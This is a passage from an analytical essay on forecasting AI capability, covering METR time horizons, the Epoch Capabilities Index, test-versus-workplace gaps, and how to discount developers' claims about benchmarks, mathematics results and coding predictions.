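The time a task takes humans also measures difficulty better in some fields than in others. It predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of job tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The resulting horizons ranked the models sensibly, and a differently shaped curve gave similar rankings and horizons. But the length of the horizons depended on the choice of human baseline and the type of problem, so "a horizon of one week" is hard to interpret without knowing the test suite.

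### Joining benchmarks into one index

A capability index doesn't need human times at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and assume that

score = σ(a(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, a, differs between benchmarks. It is high when the questions are all about equally hard, so that a small improvement in the model raises its score a lot.

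No single benchmark could reveal all of these numbers. The method works because many models have taken several tests, as in this invented example.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. A score of 73% then puts Model A at 1, and a score of 88% puts Model B at 2. Model B's 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model C is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but the method puts C three units ahead and predicts that A would score 12% on the hard test. We could not compare A with C if Model B had not taken both tests.

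Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius, and Ho and colleagues set them using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The public index uses the same method but a different scale, so GPT-5 scores about 2.65 in the original study and 150 on the public index.

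On the original scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The index rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, but the two are consistent, because Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Their conversion formula is

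time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 180 minutes, between METR's estimates of 138 minutes on version 1.0 and 214 on version 1.1. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles in just over four months. (Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.) This estimate is close to METR's 4.3 months, and most of the evidence behind it comes from tests other than METR's.

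Because the index reduces a model's capability to a single number, a forecast based on it alone would miss differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than predicted from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Difficulty is also hardest to estimate for the newest and most demanding benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the results about equally well, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate how hard these tests are.

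### A small pool of data

The two measures are only as reliable as the public record of test results, which is thin. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from that record but ended up auditing it in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The paper's data cover 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with downloadable weights.

A forecaster needs both the time horizon and the training compute of the same systems to estimate how much the horizon lengthens with each tenfold increase in compute. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon on METR's version 1.1. All 26 systems with a horizon were closed, and their developers mostly keep training compute secret. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute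 estimate. A line fitted to the seven points won't separate the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms or more computing at the time of use.

Much of the record also comes from one source, METR's version 1.1, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the record is only as varied as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. The sample is not a census, and Costa selected systems partly for their relevance to compute and time horizons, which may have raised METR's share. The reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian also used METR's data, so their results show how much the choice of analysis matters but not what a different set of tasks would have produced.

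Costa also compared the two METR suites using the seven systems that had horizons on both. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of one unit on version 1.0 became 1.21 units on version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so two models a factor of 2 apart on the old suite were typically a factor of 2.3 apart on the new one. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without correcting for this stretch would mistake part of it for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the stretch precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

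### A scale without equal units

More data would not answer Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Lewis argues that AI tests can usually show which of two models is better but never by how much. A thermometer does have equal units, because each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Scientists call this an interval scale, and it makes sense to ask whether something is rising steadily or speeding up only if it is measured on such a scale.

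The capability index's units depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances between models. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

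Treating hours as units of capability leads to strange results, even though they look like a more natural unit. METR's corrected horizon estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between these two models, released less than three months apart, would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs rises very quickly as a task becomes harder for them. Someone who can recall a multiplication table in seconds might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. METR's data are consistent with this explanation, since each extra six percentage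 points on its suite corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

This objection doesn't affect forecasts stated in the units of the measure. "By the end of 2028, a model will have a 50% time horizon of one month on METR's tasks" is a clear prediction whether the step from a week to a month is large or small. Rankings are mostly unaffected too. But a forecaster can't conclude from the chart that AI becomes twice as capable every four months, or that a model with twice the horizon will be twice as useful.

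Claims of acceleration are the hardest to defend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use automatic checks for reinforcement learning. Both the capability index and METR's time horizon start rising faster in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, so each seems to confirm the other.

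Lewis offers another explanation. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The tasks in METR's suite also change in kind as they get harder. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time, and at 98% per step it does so 67% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, which they did at about the time of the bend.

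Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Reasoning models may really have sped up progress, and both explanations could be partly right. But a join between two groups of tasks can change the trend's slope only once, so a doubling time that kept shrinking within a single group of long tasks would need another cause.

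## Checking test results against real work

A model with a time horizon of one working week on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a week of somebody's job. To compare models fairly, METR needs tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions and that a program can mark, but most paid work doesn't meet these requirements.

### What a clean task leaves out

METR has listed the main differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases a critique on them. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no colleagues or competitors. They rarely require an agent to conserve resources, a single mistake rarely causes the whole task to fail, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 features of this kind. In the original study of March 2025, no model succeeded at more than 30%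 of the messier half. Models have improved greatly since then, but even the messier half was scored automatically, so it was still less messy than most jobs.

Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as which of two databases is out of date, or why a colleague rejected the obvious solution last year. METR found that the engineers who maintained its own software solved problems from it 5 to 18 times faster than contractors of the kind whose times METR normally uses. Like those contractors, an agent with only the written instructions lacks this knowledge.

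Tests often set a lower standard than employers do. A METR note on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, found that projects would not accept many of the code changes that pass it (linked in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). Code that works can still be hard to read, or it can duplicate something the project already has.

People at work often have to decide what would count as success. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

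Finally, someone has to check whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and after a failure the researcher does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, delegating takes 3 hours 19 minutes on average, longer than doing the task by hand. At a 46% success rate, it takes 2 hours 37 minutes. If a program can do the checking instantly, the average at that same success rate falls to 1 hour 37 minutes, so an agent saves much more time on tasks that a program can check.

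In METR's first trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. More recent models seem to save developers time, but METR could not tell how much from its follow-up, because some developers refused to take part or held back the work they expected AI to help with most.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents finished 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code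 that runs finished models for users.

These rates exclude tasks that an agent finished after a hint from a person. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because some of the remaining tasks may have needed only a small correction. OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), found in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

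According to the September report, OpenAI sampled work that members of its research organisation had chosen to give to agents, including work from people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not establish.

If OpenAI did the same for the November figures, the exclusions could have changed the success rate considerably. Suppose 30 tasks in every 100 had an unclear outcome. A success rate of 46% among the other 70 means 32 successes, so the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because tasks with a clear outcome tend to have a clear goal and are presumably easier.

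The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the overall rate from 36% to 47%. Over a longer period, changes in what people delegate probably lower the rate more than they raise it, because people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, although high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate how much the agents improved, which researchers could check by running October's agents on March's tasks.

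By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio does not measure how much faster the research is going, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that running agents this much produces 3.1 times as much science.

### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about work whose outcome is hard to establish. In November, Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind. In one, the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

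The second task resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Mythos 5.1. LMCA contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models each score the arguments, and the benchmark compares their scores. This avoids having to settle the philosophical questions, but it treats the experts' opinion as correct, so a model that gave an argument a lower score because of a flaw the experts had missed would lose marks.

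Two tasks are very few for a conclusion about judgement in general, and the zero on the first is hard to interpret. If METR's staff had looked at ten designs, a model whose designs are useful a quarter of the time would have had a 6% chance of producing no useful ones. It would also help to know how often the staff find their own colleagues' first proposals useful, which is surely well below 100%. Readers also cannot tell from a score of zero whether models are improving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results, but thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

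Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a task without improving more slowly at it. If the LMCA trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On a test of research taste, in which models design experiments that get good results from little computing power, progress sped up around the start of 2026. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree, arguing that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow and that skills learned on verifiable tasks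 partly carry over to others.

Todd's examples are good evidence that models' judgement is improving. They are weaker evidence about how fast it will improve in real work, because each uses a task that somebody had already found a way to score. The research-taste test, for example, measures the performance achieved with a given amount of computing power, so it is close to a verifiable task. Designing an evaluation that METR would want to use is a better example of the missing skill, and nobody has measured a trend for that yet.

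### Naam's 33-fold gap

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam uses success rates inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Google published its data, which are comparable to OpenAI's, with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

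Naam then uses the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate their 80% horizon on METR's tasks. The estimate is 33 times the workplace figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google, which implies somewhat over six hours in both cases. Naam also compares the workplace figures with a reconstructed trend for the best models, which gives 26.7 hours on 1 September. The gaps are then 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google. With the *AI 2027* scenario in place of the METR estimates, they are 111-fold and 114-fold.

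The 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high. METR's later tests reportedly put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week, and an 80% horizon is usually several times shorter. Six or seven hours fits much better, so the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are more credible. They also partly address the objection, which Naam discusses, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure.

The two monthly success rates in EconoTimes allow a rough check of the workplace side. The table shows the results of drawing the type of curve METR uses through the midpoints of the two length bands.

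| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon in the last row is 16 minutes for October, close to Naam's 12. Its slow growth also fits Naam's claim that the gap is widening, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recently has, would grow almost fourfold in seven months. But the 80% horizon is extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had completed 10% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, it would appear to have fallen from 28 minutes to 16. The 50% horizon is closer to the data. At 50%, METR's horizon of a working week is about 18 times the workplace horizon, which doubles about every five months.

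A horizon of around 12 minutes may also be hard to estimate precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. If real work is similar, a slight change in agents' success rate could move the 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 30, or the reverse. The 6.6-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be about 13 times as long as a 30-minute horizon and about 200 times as long as a 2-minute one.

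A more basic problem is that the two horizons measure different things. METR's hours are the time taken by a contractor who is new to the project. METR found that maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster than these contractors. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Ordinary uncertainty in METR's human times could not narrow the gap that much, since ErnestScribbler found that even a large systematic error would shift horizons only 2.3-fold.

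METR's agents also get complete instructions at the start. A researcher who has an agent open all day may type one line and expect to correct the agent later, but OpenAI doesn't count a task as an unaided success after even one correction.

Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, such as finding the cause of a bug that does not exist. Naam also addresses this objection, which affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If one task in five were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, and an agent with any other failures would have no 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, October's 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes, twice the figure in the table.

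Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. On the ECI, its best public model was level with OpenAI's in late October, so any large lead would have to come from unreleased models or from better use of them. The public evidence isn't enough to show whether Anthropic has such a lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's.

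Much of the 33-fold gap therefore probably comes from comparing different kinds of hours, instructions and success. But Naam is still right that a six-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can reliably do six hours of a colleague's work on its own.

### What the gap means for a ten-year forecast

For a forecast to 2036, whether the gap between the test and workplace horizons is growing matters more than its size. Naam's figures for OpenAI give an 80% horizon in October 2026 of 6.6 hours on tests and 12 minutes at work. If these are right and the test horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of human work (167 hours) in early 2028. When agents can do a month of real work then depends on how quickly the workplace horizon doubles.

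| Gap between tests and work | Workplace doubling time | Workplace 80% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | 3 months | March 2029 |
| Constant | 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| Widening slowly | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| Widening quickly | 12 months | Mid-2036 |

A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which delays every milestone by 18 months. Ignoring that delay would be a serious error in a forecast for 2028 but a modest one in a forecast for 2036. If both horizons doubled every seven months, the delay would be almost three years. If the gap is closing, a forecaster who always subtracts 18 months of progress will be too pessimistic. If it is widening, the delay keeps growing, and a forecaster could predict METR's chart perfectly for ten years and still be off by most of a decade about when AI can do real work.

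OpenAI's figures suggest a widening gap from March to October, moderate at 50% success and large at 80%. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is weak evidence for a ten-year trend, and the slow growth of the 80% horizon may not last. Agents' success at OpenAI falls only gradually as tasks get longer, which suggests that many of their failures on short tasks have causes other than length, such as missing context or unclear requests. Fixing these problems, for example by giving agents access to a team's past discussions, could help with tasks of every length. On October's curve, tripling the odds of success would raise the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 46% to 72% and make the 80% horizon about five times as long.

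## Discounting what developers say about their systems

Most of what outsiders know about how AI performs inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. Their staff use new models before anyone else does, so their statements are useful evidence. But the companies choose what to publish, and they have a stake in what people believe.

### Why developers oversell, undersell or stay silent

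Investors pay for what they expect a company's models to do years from now, so a bold forecast can bring in money. It can also bring in customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference held by the software company Salesforce in October 2025 that AI had made Anthropic's teams roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Impressive results probably help recruitment too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal. Companies also use their results to influence policy. OpenAI cited cases where its models had helped researchers in a submission to the White House's science office.

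Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), suggests that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join AI companies. If so, developers' forecasts can be sincere and still too early.

Developers also have reasons to understate what their systems can do. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's safety rules, and it restricted work on the model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, though OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI published the finding, but another company might prefer not to look very hard for a result that would slow its research. Such a finding could also lead to regulation, and if the model later did harm, the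 company would have difficulty arguing in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic did with its redactions in METR's report. Companies keep their best models to themselves for months, too. In First Proof, a February 2026 test of research mathematics, the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, according to Scientific American. A developer's silence about an ability is therefore only weak evidence that its models lack it.

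### A special model on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta also entered a different version in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version ranked near the top, but Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters.

Meta had accurately labelled the entry "Experimental", and the rules did not forbid customised models. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that readers were not told that the result did not apply to the public version. The site's operator, LMArena, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer", and it changed its rules. The released model then ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch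 AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses benchmark scores instead of votes, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, so the model was respectable but well behind the leaders.

Meta had also tested many versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 in the run-up to the release. Companies could withhold scores they disliked, which inflates the published results even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Collecting new votes on the winner alone would remove this bias. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a competitor that had entered its own models, but this does not affect the statistical argument.

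A model can also score well because its training included the test questions or very similar ones. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of training on similar questions. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, so both could have trained on a great deal of it without seeing a leaked test question.

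Favourable test conditions can have a similar effect, as with the very different ARC-AGI-3 scores that OpenAI and ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra.

### Mathematics without the failures

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on the site. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts Bloom's objection that the model had only found published solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means that Bloom does not know of a solution. Sellke's statement was therefore true, but Weil's, which differed by only a couple of words, was false, and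 he deleted the post.

People with nothing to sell make this mistake too. That Christmas, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that AI had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August 2026, it wrote that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, and OpenAI changed the text. Reports of the cost also differed. OpenAI had put it at under $2,000 for each result, while the magazine reported $2,000 for all ten.

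A more serious gap was that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed failures on other major problems but did not say how many.

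Google DeepMind reported in May that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, the average cost per solved problem was nearly $12,000.

OpenAI did the same for its next release, on 6 October, after taking advice from a group of mathematicians. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on attempted problems and estimates of computing costs. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 papers on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares this with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. It also reports that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, as fully solved, which lowers the rate to 6%.

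Which figure matters depends on the forecast. A forecaster needs the 6% to estimate the chance that the model will solve the next problem on a similar list. One success is enough to show that AI can prove important new theorems, and Leech and colleagues count at least three results of the highest theoretical interest. OpenAI put the average computing time at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, but the most famous result in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more.

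### Two predictions and their outcomes

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said at the time that 20% to 30% was more likely (Fortune, 2025).

Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. In the autumn, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction as applied to all code. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. Claude's estimates are rough, but they fall so far short of the prediction that the roughness matters little.

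In October, Amodei said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, and that AI wrote about 90% of the code for most teams there. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the prediction as being about Anthropic, the reading most favourable to Amodei, and concluded that it had still not come true. Both claims could be true, because Amodei's figure was for most teams rather than the whole company. If 60% of the code came from teams where AI wrote 90% of it, and the rest from teams where AI wrote 40%, AI would have written 70% of the company's code.

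By January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said that Claude wrote every line of the 49 code changes he submitted in two days, and an OpenAI researcher known as Roon had also stopped writing code by hand, according to Fortune (2026).

| Whose code | Reported share written by AI | Was it 90% within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | About 40%; 20–25% in production (autumn 2025) | No, by a wide margin |
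| Anthropic's | About 90% for most teams, according to Amodei; less than 90% overall, according to Redwood Research (autumn 2025) | Probably not, but fairly close |
| Some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI | 100% (January 2026) | Possibly |

Krishna's 20% to 30% was about right for code in production, so each executive had a figure that supported their view. Differences in adoption explain most of the gap between the rows. Anthropic's engineers had early access to the models and strong reasons to use them, while most programmers worked elsewhere, on code that Anthropic's staff had never seen. As a forecast for Anthropic's engineers, the prediction was a little early, but as a forecast for the software industry it was badly wrong.

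OpenAI's prediction also depended on a definition. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

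This definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. OpenAI's evidence included more experiments per researcher and fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and both fit the claim. But people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and "a few days" is several times as long. OpenAI missed the goal if an intern must usually finish such work alone, but may have reached it well before September if an intern only has to succeed sometimes, with help.

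To its credit, OpenAI published enough detail for others to apply a stricter standard, and Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters who want to check whether it meets that goal should write down the minimum success rate and a limit on human help before the company announces a result.

### How late are company leaders?

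These two cases make company leaders look somewhat optimistic. Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after comparing several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

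A rival scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives much lower marks. By early September it had settled five forecasts and marked only one correct. Three of the five came from company leaders, and all three missed: Amodei's 90%, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

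Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The Ledger scores a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd's rule treats a delay of up to a year on a six-month forecast as a small error. The samples also differ. The Ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and three forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's record. Todd's rule depends just as much on which claims are included. Amodei's 90% forecast fits the rule if it was about Anthropic's code, but AI's share of everyone's code was less than half that after six months. Musk's claim has already taken about twice as long as he allowed. If Krishna counts as a company leader, at least one leader was not too optimistic.

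The period also favored people who had predicted fast progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. It did. Because all these forecasts depended on the same trend, a dozen that came nearly true are closer to one success than to twelve. The same people might have looked far too optimistic in a slower year and a half.

Only claims with short deadlines can be checked within 18 months, and the largest claims have later deadlines. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Tripling the time from that prediction to the end of 2027 would give a date around the start of 2034. Todd's evidence cannot show whether a rule that worked over months also works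 over years.

### The cost of dismissing it all as hype

After Weil's mistake about the Erdős problems, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) described OpenAI's path to superintelligence as "looking ever fuzzier". Less than three months later, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

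Other sceptical verdicts became outdated just as quickly. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged current models to be at "about the level of a contest problem", a view that The Algorithmic Bridge calls obsolete by May. In February, Scientific American concluded from the First Proof results that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians", since no model had come close to solving all ten problems. But OpenAI (2026) thought that at least five of its own ten attempts at these problems, which came from the research of leading experts, were probably correct. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) described models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It mentioned an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, as Williams reported, an Anthropic mathematician announced a complete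 proof found with Claude.

Litt was describing the models of the time and may well have been right about them, but it is a mistake to use such a description as a forecast when the models are changing every few months. Some critics did reject forecasts outright. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

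Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a developer's claim. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a model can do something, and its developer then announces that it can. If the developer is twice as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to 46%. If the developer would make the claim either way, the chance stays at 30%. It should fall only if the developer is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which would be unusual. When a claim is discredited, as Weil's was, the forecaster should return to about 30%, or slightly lower, because a company with a real example would probably have used it. A drop to 5% would be too large, because a developer's exaggeration is not strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

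### From "within 12 months" to a range of dates

To avoid both errors, a forecaster can put four questions to any developer's claim.

Results from outside tests deserve more weight than results from developers' own tests, and so do claims from companies that agree to outside testing. When First Proof introduced stricter rules for its second round, only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted them.

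**On what?** The answer should identify the exact model and the tasks, with the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

How much to discount a developer's claim depends partly on what outsiders have access to. Anyone can check a Lean proof, so it matters little that OpenAI produced it. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the prompts contributed to the other results.

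**Against which earlier claim?** The same company may have promised something larger, or used an easier definition, the last time.

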